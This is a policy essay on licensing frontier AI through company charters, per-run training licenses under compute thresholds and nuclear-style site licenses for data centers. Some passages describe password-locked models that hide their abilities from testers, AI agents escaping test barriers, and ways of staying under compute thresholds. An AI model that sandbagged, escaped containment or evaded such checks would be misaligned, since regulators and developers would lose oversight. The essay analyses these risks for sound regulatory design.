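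The pilot did not settle whether regulators can certify companies. The FDA never had a group of precertified companies whose products it could compare with everyone else's, so nobody learned whether companies with good appraisals make safer software. The legal obstacle would matter less for AI, because Congress could write a developer license into a new statute.

The FDA's five principles for appraising companies did not cover finances. Pear Therapeutics, a pilot participant that made apps for treating addiction and insomnia, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, seven months after the pilot ended. An AI regulator that copied the principles could approve an excellent company that was about to lose the staff responsible for its quality.

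### A federal charter for AI companies

In October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposed the National AI Charter Act, the first detailed US plan that clearly makes the company the main thing to be licensed. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, 2026). Jayapal modeled the charter mainly on bank charters and would shut down companies that broke its terms. The Act is still a framework, and she has not introduced it as a bill.

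Under the proposal described in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years. Each company's board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal adds that executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offenses.

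The quarterly certificates may be the most useful of these duties. An executive who signs one has a personal reason to find out whether staff did the safety tests, and a false certificate gives prosecutors something definite to investigate. The board seats are harder to judge. A safety specialist might notice a weak test that other directors would miss, but three new directors on a large board could lose every vote.

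Congressional approval is a much greater departure from modern banking. Until the late 1830s, US legislatures usually granted bank charters one at a time, and applicants sometimes got them through bribery or political connections. In 1838, New York passed a law that let anyone who met general conditions open a bank. The Second Bank of the United States, which Congress had chartered for 20 years, lost its federal charter after President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal in 1832. If Congress had to reapprove AI companies every ten years, a company's prospects might depend as much on the party in power as on its safety record.

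The number of applicants could also be very large. Jayapal's $1 billion threshold applies to a company's total value, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's applies to a single year's research spending, and many startups worth $1 billion spend only a small fraction of that on research. CB Insights, a market research firm, counted nearly 500 private AI companies worth at least $1 billion in August 2025. If all of them needed charters, Congress would face nearly 500 first applications and then an average of about 50 renewals a year. The real number would depend on the meaning of "AI company", which, as Broadband Breakfast notes, the framework does not define.

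Jayapal would also make companies choose between owning AI infrastructure and owning AI systems, much as Congress separated commercial banks from investment banks after the crash of 1929. She confirmed to an interviewer that Amazon Web Services would have to give up one or the other, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026). The aim is to stop cloud and chip companies from controlling the developers that depend on them. Developers would have to rent their data centers, so a single permit covering both developer and site, like the English environmental permit for a factory, would rarely be possible. The government would need another way to regulate the data centers' owners.

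The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the framework's prospects, though probably not enough. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump has publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the AI industry, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need many Republican votes even if they were united.

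### Whether a license protects the companies that have one

The usual objection to licensing developers is that it would protect today's leading companies. Writing for Brookings, Wheeler argues that broadcast licenses kept out competitors and created near-monopolies, whose owners used their wealth to gain political power and weaken the conditions attached to the licenses. Guha and colleagues also warn that licensing could reduce competition, since established companies can more easily afford to comply. This suspicion is reasonable, given that the chief executive of OpenAI and the president of Microsoft were among the first to ask for licenses.

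But a difference between radio and AI weakens Wheeler's comparison. Two radio stations in the same town cannot use the same frequency without interfering with each other, so the government had to turn some applicants away. One company's training run does not stop another's, so a regulator could license every developer that passed the tests, just as a state licenses every competent driver. The law could require this and forbid the regulator to consider whether the market already has enough AI companies.

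Wheeler himself says that AI models are not scarce like the airwaves, but he concludes from this that licensing the largest companies would leave many harmful uses untouched. He recalls that the FCC once closed an illegal radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and argues that freely available models would make "pirate AI" just as easy. His argument is a good reason not to rely on developer licenses alone. It is also in some tension with his first objection, because a license that anyone can get around will not protect its holders very well.

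Another reply is to set the threshold high. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold spares startups the cost of compliance and lets officials concentrate on a few companies. The burden then falls most heavily on companies just above the threshold. A compliance cost of $20 million a year, for example, would be 2% of the budget of a developer spending $1 billion but 0.1% for a rival spending $20 billion.

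Waiting for a license could hurt a newcomer much more than the paperwork. If it had already rented 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, it would pay $4.8 million for every day they stood idle, or nearly $900 million over six months. Meanwhile, its licensed rivals would be training new models. A strict deadline for decisions would therefore help competition more than a lower application fee. Preliminary approval would also let the newcomer put off renting chips until it was close to getting its license.

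Banking offers some evidence on how far licensing keeps newcomers out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, more than a hundred new banks opened in the United States in a typical year, and afterward the number fell almost to zero. Many bankers blamed stricter regulation. The Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated in 2014 that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened anyway, because of the weak economy and low interest rates. Regulation could therefore account for up to a quarter of the fall, which is less than its critics claimed.

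Jayapal answers the objection by making competition rules a condition of the license. Her charter would bar AI companies from owning search or social media businesses, and the government could break up a company that used its dominance to suppress competitors. These rules could be effective against today's largest companies, though the companies with the most to lose could also spend the most on lobbying for exemptions. Wheeler's account of broadcasting suggests that the competition rules would be among the first to be removed.

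### Large developers under state law

California, New York and Illinois already regulate large frontier developers without licensing them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or have started to. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have further duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

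*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as leaving companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check their claims. California does not approve a company's framework before work starts. A developer with a weak framework can train its model as planned if it publishes the framework and follows it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, now uses the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but the office does not examine their competence or finances before they may build a model. Illinois' SB 315 appears to use the same thresholds, and it was the first state law to require annual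 independent audits, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

A revenue threshold is easy to apply, but it can miss a well-funded company with no sales. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in June 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. Such a company could avoid California's heavier duties however much it spent on training. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would cover it as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year, and Jayapal's valuation threshold would cover it even earlier.

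Congress may nevertheless adopt the states' approach. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a safety framework (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). It could also override all three state laws (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would create licenses for the independent organizations that check developers, but not for the developers themselves.

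## Licensing the training run

A company with a developer license could start any training run it liked, including one it expected to produce a far more capable model than any in existence. A training license would let the regulator decide on each run before it began. The developer would have to describe the model it planned to build, and officials could refuse permission or demand precautions, such as better protection for the weights.

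### Why act before the model exists

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that licensing only the release of a model might be too late if the model could cause large-scale harm. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. One reason it gave was that a thief can copy a model as soon as its weights exist. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse a stolen model than could build one. When Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week. Meta had given out the weights itself, so the episode is better evidence of how fast a leaked model spreads than of how easily a thief could steal one.

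Developers also use their models before releasing them. They pay outside workers to test a model and let their own staff work with it, which makes it hard to separate development from deployment. A company might never release a model, and instead use it to produce inventions to sell.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a development license could require security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new run. They acknowledge that governments less often require approval at this stage, but they give two American precedents. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone tests it, and most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins must register, pass a security assessment and submit to inspections. In both cases the danger exists before there is any product to sell. They do not recommend licensing the models of 2023,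 for which they think the burden might be excessive.

Not all of these arguments require a decision on each run. The risk of theft is a reason to license secure data centers, and a deployment license could cover internal use. A training license would let the regulator match the precautions to the model. A building that is secure enough for this year's model may be inadequate for next year's, and someone has to judge that before there are any weights to steal. The regulator could also stop one alarming project without closing the company.

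### A procedure borrowed from aircraft

*Certified Safe* (2024) gives a detailed proposal for approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product until a regulator accepts test evidence about it. It would also require an earlier approval before training. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would run the system, which is based on the Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for certifying new types of aircraft. Under the proposal, a government could begin with approval before release and add the training stage later, once models become more attractive to thieves.

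The developer first talks informally with the agency and reports how much compute it plans to use. Runs above 10^26 FLOP must go through the whole procedure, and the agency can also require it for a slightly smaller run or one with an unusual design. At this point the agency knows little except what the developer has told it. It can compare the reported figure with the size of the cluster the developer has rented, but it cannot know whether the developer will change its plans.

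Next comes the application for permission to train, which a board of officials and independent experts examines. The application has five parts:

- the design of the model, its training data and where the developer intends to deploy it;
- a timeline for each stage of training, with the number of operations;
- estimates of what the model will be able to do at various points during training;
- safety measures, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than expected;
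- the data centers and their security.

Officials can inspect the data center and read the code, but the estimates are harder to check. Developers produce them by training a series of small models and extrapolating from the results, using regularities called scaling laws. Scaling laws predict fairly well how accurately a larger model will guess the next word of a text, but much less well whether it can break into a bank's computers. The application therefore gives a range for each estimate. A developer might predict, for example, that the half-trained model will solve 20% to 35% of a set of hacking problems.

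*Certified Safe* relies on self-interest to keep developers honest in their estimates. A developer that overestimates has to pay for unnecessary security, while one that underestimates may have to pause partway through training. For the developer in the earlier example, each day of that pause would cost $4.8 million in rent. But a developer could avoid both penalties by giving very wide ranges, so the board would have to reject ranges that were too wide.

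If the board is satisfied, the agency issues a training authorization that lists the approved data centers, timeline, total computing power and required precautions. The developer can begin once it notifies the agency. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and tests it. If the results fall outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its forecasts for the rest of the run and may have to tighten security. The board can also halt training. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast. In the 29-day run described earlier, that would happen on the tenth day, so the agency would need testers on call.

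Checkpoint tests show what the model can do at that moment, but they can understate its abilities for two reasons. A model that has only been pretrained answers questions clumsily, which can hide what it knows, so the developer has to train each checkpoint further before testing it. A dishonest developer could also hide a model's abilities deliberately. Researchers have trained "password-locked" models that perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret word. The agency would need proof that the model it tested was a faithful copy of the one in training.

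During training, the agency and the developer also agree on what the finished model must satisfy. The agency leads on the list of requirements, called the certification basis, and the developer leads on planning experiments to show that the model meets each one. Aircraft requirements can be very exact. For instance, the emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after a landing. The FAA also writes special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Similarly, if checkpoints suggested that an AI model would be able to browse the web by itself, the agency might require it to obey websites' rules for automated visitors.

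Agreeing on the tests during training saves time, because testing can start as soon as the model is finished. But the agency has to write much of the list of tests before it knows what the finished model can do. *Certified Safe* treats the difficulty of writing a complete list as one of the greatest threats to the scheme. When training ends, the developer carries out the agreed tests, and the agency decides whether to allow release.

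### Counting to 10^26

The whole procedure depends on whether a run crosses the threshold. For the kind of model that developers now train, the number of operations is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. During training, the model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 1% below the 10^26 threshold, so the run would need no license. Training on another 400 billion tokens would put it above the threshold.

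Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. A regulator that used the model's total size would overestimate the computing power by a factor of about 18.

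Developers can do this arithmetic before they start, so they know whether they need permission. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes this as a large part of a compute threshold's appeal. Officials can also measure and verify computing power much more easily than they can measure danger. But the paper warns that computing power is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk.

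Developers who know the compute threshold in advance can also avoid it more easily. Toner and Fist, who held workshops on frontier AI rules for two Washington think tanks in 2023, compared a compute threshold to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000. Many people responded to that rule by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. Toner and Fist concluded that requiring training licenses would be difficult at that time, partly because it would encourage similar avoidance and partly because government agencies lacked expertise.

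California's legislature tried two ways of keeping a threshold up to date in SB 1047, the bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. An early version also covered models below the computing threshold if they were likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, so it would have covered more models as training methods improved. The final version dropped this test and covered a model only if its training cost more than $100 million, so it would have covered fewer models as chips got cheaper. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example costs about $140 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost less than $100 million after about a year, and the bill would no longer cover it.

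### One run or two

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP in March, then trains the same weights further in June with another 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but neither session reached 10^26 on its own.

Whether a law covers the model depends on which computation the law counts. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on any "training run" above 10^26 operations, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024). On a literal reading, the developer would have had nothing to report, because it had two runs and neither exceeded the threshold. California's SB 53 counts the original training together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so it would treat the June model as a single model above the threshold. The European Union counts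 cumulative training compute and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, so its rules would apply in March. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or expecting to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

| Rule | What it counts | The March and June sessions |
|---|---|---|
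| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Each training run above 10^26 | Arguably two runs, neither covered |
| California, SB 53 | The original training and later changes, above 10^26 | One model, covered after June |
| European Union, AI Act | All training of the model, above 10^25 | Covered from March |

None of these rules requires a license, and requiring one makes the timing harder. At the speed assumed earlier, the June session would cross 10^26 FLOP after about 12 of its 17 days. Since the developer plans to cross that threshold, it would have to apply before June. By then it would already have trained the March weights without any security conditions. A lower threshold for notification, perhaps 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would at least alert the regulator in March.

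The problem gets worse if a different company does the June training. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines are not binding, but it will base its enforcement of the law on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model is responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that repeated the full 6 × 10^25 FLOP would qualify, but three companies could each add 30% in turn, nearly doubling the total, without any of them qualifying. PYMNTS reports that the Commission has called when a modified model gets a new provider "a difficult question".

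These puzzles arise even when developers are not trying to evade the rules. Training a large model takes many sessions. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. A regulator can easily treat these restarts as parts of one run. It is harder to decide how to treat a run when a developer dislikes the results, goes back to a checkpoint from the previous week and continues with different data. The abandoned week contributed nothing to the final weights, but the data center's records would still show the computing power it used.

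A second large session is normal because models go through reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts many problems, and the training software strengthens whatever led to good answers. In July 2025, xAI said it had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning on its Grok 4 model as for pretraining. The June session in the example could be this stage.

Some of the computing power used to develop a model goes into running or training other models. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text written by an existing model. A model with 500 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter to write each token, so writing 10 trillion tokens would take 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The European guidelines count this compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. They also add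 a large model's training compute to that of any smaller model distilled from it, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes. This closes a loophole when one company owns both models, but an outside developer who distills the larger model may not know how much compute it took to train. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training a version of LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model whose training compute had not been published. Their model was weaker than OpenAI's, but a better copy would raise the same difficulty.

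A model that keeps learning from its users has no final training session. If it starts at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 10^23 a day, it reaches the 10^26 threshold on the hundredth day, although that day's training is no different from any other's. An AI agent that helps design its successor creates the opposite problem, because it might start a thousand small experiments of 10^23 FLOP each. Together they would use 10^26 FLOP, but no single model would come close to the threshold, and perhaps no employee would have planned the whole series. The application procedure in *Certified Safe* assumes that someone at the company knows the plan before training begins.

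A law could avoid many of these disputes by counting all the compute that went into a set of weights, including earlier training and the generation of synthetic data. Developers would need permission before the total crossed the threshold, and perhaps again each time it grew by, say, half. This would cover restarts and reinforcement learning, but not the thousand experiments.

### What computing power still predicts

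A threshold based on computing power makes sense only if computing power predicts what a model can do. Comparisons over time have shown that this relationship shifts. *Certified Safe* points out that Gopher, the best language model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, yet two years later a model with only 7 billion outperformed it.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw a more serious problem in that training thresholds do not count the computing power a model uses after training. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, perhaps because they were running short of good text. Meanwhile, "reasoning" models improved by working through a problem at length before answering, and part of that improvement comes from computing power used after training. Caputo doubted that the European phrase "cumulative compute used for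 training" would cover reasoning models unless officials stretched it. The Commission's guidelines later that year stretched it to include synthetic data and other improvements made during training, but could not extend it to the use of a finished model.

The models of early 2025 support part of his argument. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from V3, using a small fraction of 10^26 FLOP, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on a hard mathematics competition. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems in the same competition, while the company's much smaller o3-mini solved 87%. A license based on pretraining would have focused on GPT-4.5, even though it was worse at mathematics than o3-mini.

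Computing power still matters, since reinforcement learning uses a lot of it and GPT-4.5 did better than o3-mini at recalling facts. Frontier models kept improving quickly through 2025 and 2026, but developers publish so little about their training that outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods. A compute threshold still seems a reasonable way to choose which runs officials examine first, but a run below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

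### From single launches to an operator's license

The FAA also licenses commercial space launches, and it has moved away from approving them a few at a time. Under its older rules, a company could get a license for specified launches of one type of rocket from one site. A broader operator license also covered only one site, and reusable rockets and spacecraft returning to Earth fell under different rules. In May 2018, as commercial launches were becoming more frequent, President Trump directed the Department of Transportation to create a single license for all types of commercial launch and reentry, and to replace detailed technical instructions with safety goals.

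The new regulation, 14 CFR Part 450, took effect in March 2021. One license can now cover many flights by the same family of vehicles, from more than one site, for up to five years. The operator must still send the FAA details of each mission, normally 60 days ahead, and must apply for a modification before doing anything the license does not authorize.

The rule has had mixed results. The FAA has 180 days to decide on an application, but companies complained that they spent many months in discussions before the agency considered their applications complete enough for that period to begin. The safety goals let companies choose their own methods but left them unsure what evidence the FAA would accept. In late 2024 the agency set up a committee with industry members to suggest changes, and in August 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Transportation to consider amending or rescinding the rule.

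A license for many flights also works best when the flights are alike. SpaceX got a Part 450 license for its experimental Starship rocket in April 2023, but it kept changing the rocket and the flight plans, so the FAA had to modify the license repeatedly. A frontier training run is more like a Starship test than a routine satellite launch, because the developer is usually trying something new.

The FAA has another advantage over an AI regulator because launch operators can calculate expected casualties, which nobody can yet do for a training run. As *Certified Safe* notes, the FAA requires this calculation for hazards such as falling debris, and the total may not exceed 0.0001, or one casualty in 10,000 launches.

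Even so, a license for a program of runs would probably work better than a license for each one. It might last two years, name the data centers, and limit total computing power and the abilities the developer expects its models to reach. The developer would notify the regulator before each large run and apply for a modification if a checkpoint exceeded the limits. Officials would rarely need to decide whether training in March and June counted as one run or two, because the program would cover both. They could also do most of their work before the developer rented its chips, so a 29-day run would not have to wait six months for approval. A series of small changes could still produce a model quite unlike the ones officials had in mind. The limit on abilities is meant to prevent this, but its effectiveness depends on the quality of the tests used to measure them.

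### Training without permission

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology) that governments can't enforce a licensing requirement for training runs, because malicious developers can ignore it. Their main example is Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023. Its developers used 384 chips for two months, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million. Kapoor and Narayanan say governments would need draconian surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation to stop projects of that size.

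Falcon was much smaller than the projects a training license would cover. It had 40 billion parameters and about a trillion training tokens, which comes to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about one four-hundredth of 10^26. Frontier developers need far more chips, usually in tightly connected clusters, and Toner and Fist observe that only a few companies run the data centers that hold them. A government can monitor a few dozen large buildings without monitoring every computer. *Certified Safe* therefore considers secret training above the threshold one of the easier problems, and secret use of a finished model inside the company a much harder one.

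Large projects also need many employees, any of whom might report a violation. Volkswagen had fitted 11 million vehicles with devices to cheat emissions tests, and in August 2015 one of its employees defied his supervisors and told regulators. A frontier developer also has to return to the regulator for its next model, so getting caught could hurt it in ways beyond a fine. The fine would still need to be large. The Commerce Department's reporting proposal carried a maximum fine of $10,000 and up to a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown (2024). At $2 per chip-hour, running 100,000 chips costs $10,000 every three minutes.

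The argument from scarcity has limits. Toner and Fist warn that strict rules for large clusters could push developers to train on scattered or less advanced chips, which would be harder to find. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a high threshold might be more feasible, but say it would gain a few years at most, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling.

The estimates in *Certified Safe* suggest they are right about the time. The computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, or six halvings, a model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP model would need only 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. About 500 of the chips in the earlier example could train it in three months, which is close to the size of the Falcon project. Cheaper chips would lower the price further. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that the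 training cost would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028.

*Certified Safe* warns that a fixed threshold would then require a license from anyone with a few chips and overwhelm the regulator. This seems mistaken, because a single chip at the earlier speed would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so small developers would stay below the threshold. The regulator's problem would instead be that small developers could build a dangerous model without needing a license. Lowering the threshold to cover them would bring back the surveillance that Kapoor and Narayanan object to.

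A training license could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably not prevent it. The value of the delay depends on how others use the time. For example, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences, and a few years would be enough to make that screening routine.

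## Licensing the site

A developer can quickly change its plans for a training run, but it cannot easily hide the chips it uses, because 100,000 of them, with cooling, draw roughly 140 megawatts, which is more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes. The closest precedent for a site license is the licensing of nuclear sites, where the regulator also has to make sure that something dangerous stays inside.

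### What inspectors would test

The model weights are the most valuable thing in the building, and they would fit on one disk. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte. An intruder could send them out in 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the site limits outbound traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit a second, the same theft takes three months, giving someone a chance to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outbound traffic for this reason. An inspector can test the limit by trying to send out a dummy file.

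A network limit does not stop an employee from carrying a disk out of the building, so inspectors would also check guards, locks and staff vetting. Smith would add programs to detect disloyal insiders and protection for the weights built into the hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that security standards could become stricter as models become more capable. Belfield cites RAND's scale of five security levels, and wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders. He thought companies might need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to withstand a foreign state.

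Developers also need somewhere to test whether a model can attack other computers. They build the software barriers around such tests and can make mistakes, as several escapes by AI agents showed in 2026. A site can add a second barrier by blocking all outside connections from the test machines, whatever the developer's software permits.

Finally, the operator would have to show in a drill that it can stop one customer's job without stopping the others. Stopping a job is less decisive than shutting down a reactor, because a developer that has copied its latest checkpoint to another data center can resume there. An order to stop therefore has to cover the copies too.

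### One company and one place

In Britain nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor on a site without a license from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the license names one company and one defined site, lasts indefinitely and cannot be transferred. A company that wants to take over a reactor must apply for its own license, and ONR revokes the old one when the new one takes effect. ONR expects the new operator to keep most of the existing staff, at least at first, because they know the plant.

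ONR examines the applicant's board, finances and staff, and checks whether an applicant with a parent company could make its own safety decisions. The applicant must also know enough to specify and check its contractors' work, which matters for any data center whose owner hires another firm to run security. Finally, the applicant must show that the site's geology, outside hazards and nearby population are compatible with a reactor.

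ONR licenses typically carry 36 standard conditions. When a company applies, it needs finished arrangements for only eight of them, including those on training and a nuclear safety committee. ONR may then watch the company work for a time as if it already had a license. An AI regulator could do the same by having the operator of a new data center guard dummy weights for a month.

Even with a license, the company must stop work on the reactor at "hold points" set by ONR until ONR gives permission to continue. These typically come before the first safety-related concrete is poured, before the fuel arrives and before the first chain reaction. A data center could have one hold point before the first frontier weights arrive and another before it connects to a second site.

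ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) gives the text of the conditions, and several would need little change for AI.

| Nuclear condition | Version for a data center | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2: keep unauthorized people out | Guards and locked server cages | The place |
| 12: only qualified people do work that affects safety | Vetting and training for staff who can copy weights or start large jobs | The people |
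| 25: record the amount and location of all radioactive material | Log every copy of the weights and every large job | The company's procedures |
| 31: shut down an operation if ordered, and restart only with consent | Stop a customer's job and keep it stopped | Both the equipment and the company |
| 34: prevent leaks, and detect any that occur | Block and detect unauthorized copying | The place |
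| 36: keep enough money and staff for safety | Keep paying the security team if a big customer leaves | The company |

Condition 25 is the hardest to carry over. A stock check can reveal the theft of nuclear fuel because less fuel remains on the site, but it cannot reveal the theft of a model by copying, which leaves the original in place. The reliability of the log of copies therefore depends on the equipment that detects copying.

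### Separate approvals for the site and the design

The United States lets a company seek approval for a nuclear plant's site and reactor design separately. Under 10 CFR Part 52, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve a site with an early site permit and certify a reactor design. A combined license then authorizes a particular company to build and operate a plant. eCFR's *Combined Licenses* lets an applicant use these earlier approvals but does not require it to. An applicant that uses a site permit need not resubmit the site analysis, but it must show that its reactor falls within the permit's limits or request a variance.

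Southern Nuclear used this procedure for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC issued the site permit in August 2009 and the combined licenses in February 2012, shortly after certifying the latest version of Westinghouse's AP1000 design. Southern still could not load fuel into the first reactor until the NRC confirmed, in August 2022, that the company had built it as the license required.

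A company that builds many similar data centers could benefit from the same arrangement. The regulator would certify a standard layout once, including its cages, network and alarms, and inspectors would check that each new building matched it. How much this saves depends on how long the layout stays in use. Every year or two, chip makers release new chips that often need different cooling and networking, so a certificate might be out of date before the company had used it many times.

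The NRC reviews both the installation and the applicant for a combined license. The application covers earthquakes, flooding and the reactor's safety systems, along with plans for physical security and cybersecurity. It must also describe the applicant's organization, technical qualifications and training program. NRC rules include a procedure for transferring an early site permit, which makes sense because much of what the permit covers would stay the same under a new owner.

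The people in the control room also need individual licenses. FindLaw's *License requirements* reproduces the rule that nobody may act as an operator or senior operator without one, and eCFR explains that only a senior operator may direct the others. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, usually on a simulator of the plant. The license ends when the operator leaves the plant's employment, so a license held by an individual can still be tied to a site.

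Under the newer Part 53 of the regulations, this requirement depends on the plant's design. eCFR's *Operator licensing* requires individual licenses for operators at plants whose safety depends on human action. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, plants that can control an accident without human action may use "generally licensed" operators, who do not each need a separate NRC decision. An AI regulator could similarly license shift supervisors at sites where a person has to notice a theft and cut the connection, but not at sites where equipment does so automatically.

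### How large a site must be

The 29-day run in the running example assumes that each chip has a theoretical maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second but does useful work at only 40% of that rate, because it spends part of its time waiting for data and for other chips:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the location and computing power of large clusters. A cluster counted if it was in a single data center and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second and connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order required only reporting, but its threshold is a natural starting point for a license.

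The cluster in the example reaches that threshold exactly. A cluster with half as many chips falls below it but could finish the same run in 58 days. The order had a separate reporting requirement for the run itself. To cover every site that could perform 10^26 FLOP within six months, a license requirement would have to start at about 16,000 of these chips.

Whether a cluster meets the threshold also depends on how one measures a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, and the order did not specify which to use. With 8-bit numbers, about 50,000 H100s would have met the threshold. Newer chips are faster, so the threshold would cover clusters with fewer and fewer chips unless the regulator raised it.

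The same arithmetic lets a data center's owner use its records to identify which customers could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP. The owner can see how long a customer used its chips, but not how many operations the customer's software performed. The run takes 28 million chip-hours at full speed and about 70 million at 40% of full speed, so a customer who used fewer than 28 million can't have completed it there. The owner could ignore smaller customers and ask the rest for an explanation, though a customer could still avoid notice by dividing its work between two owners.

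Belfield proposes giving auditors of the largest data centers regular, anonymized usage reports. He also describes how an auditor could check the reports by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to solve it in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work, which should make the check easier for developers to accept.

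### When the developer rents

At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data center, Oracle operates the computers in it and OpenAI uses them. A site license would have to name one of the three as the company in charge, or divide the duties among them.

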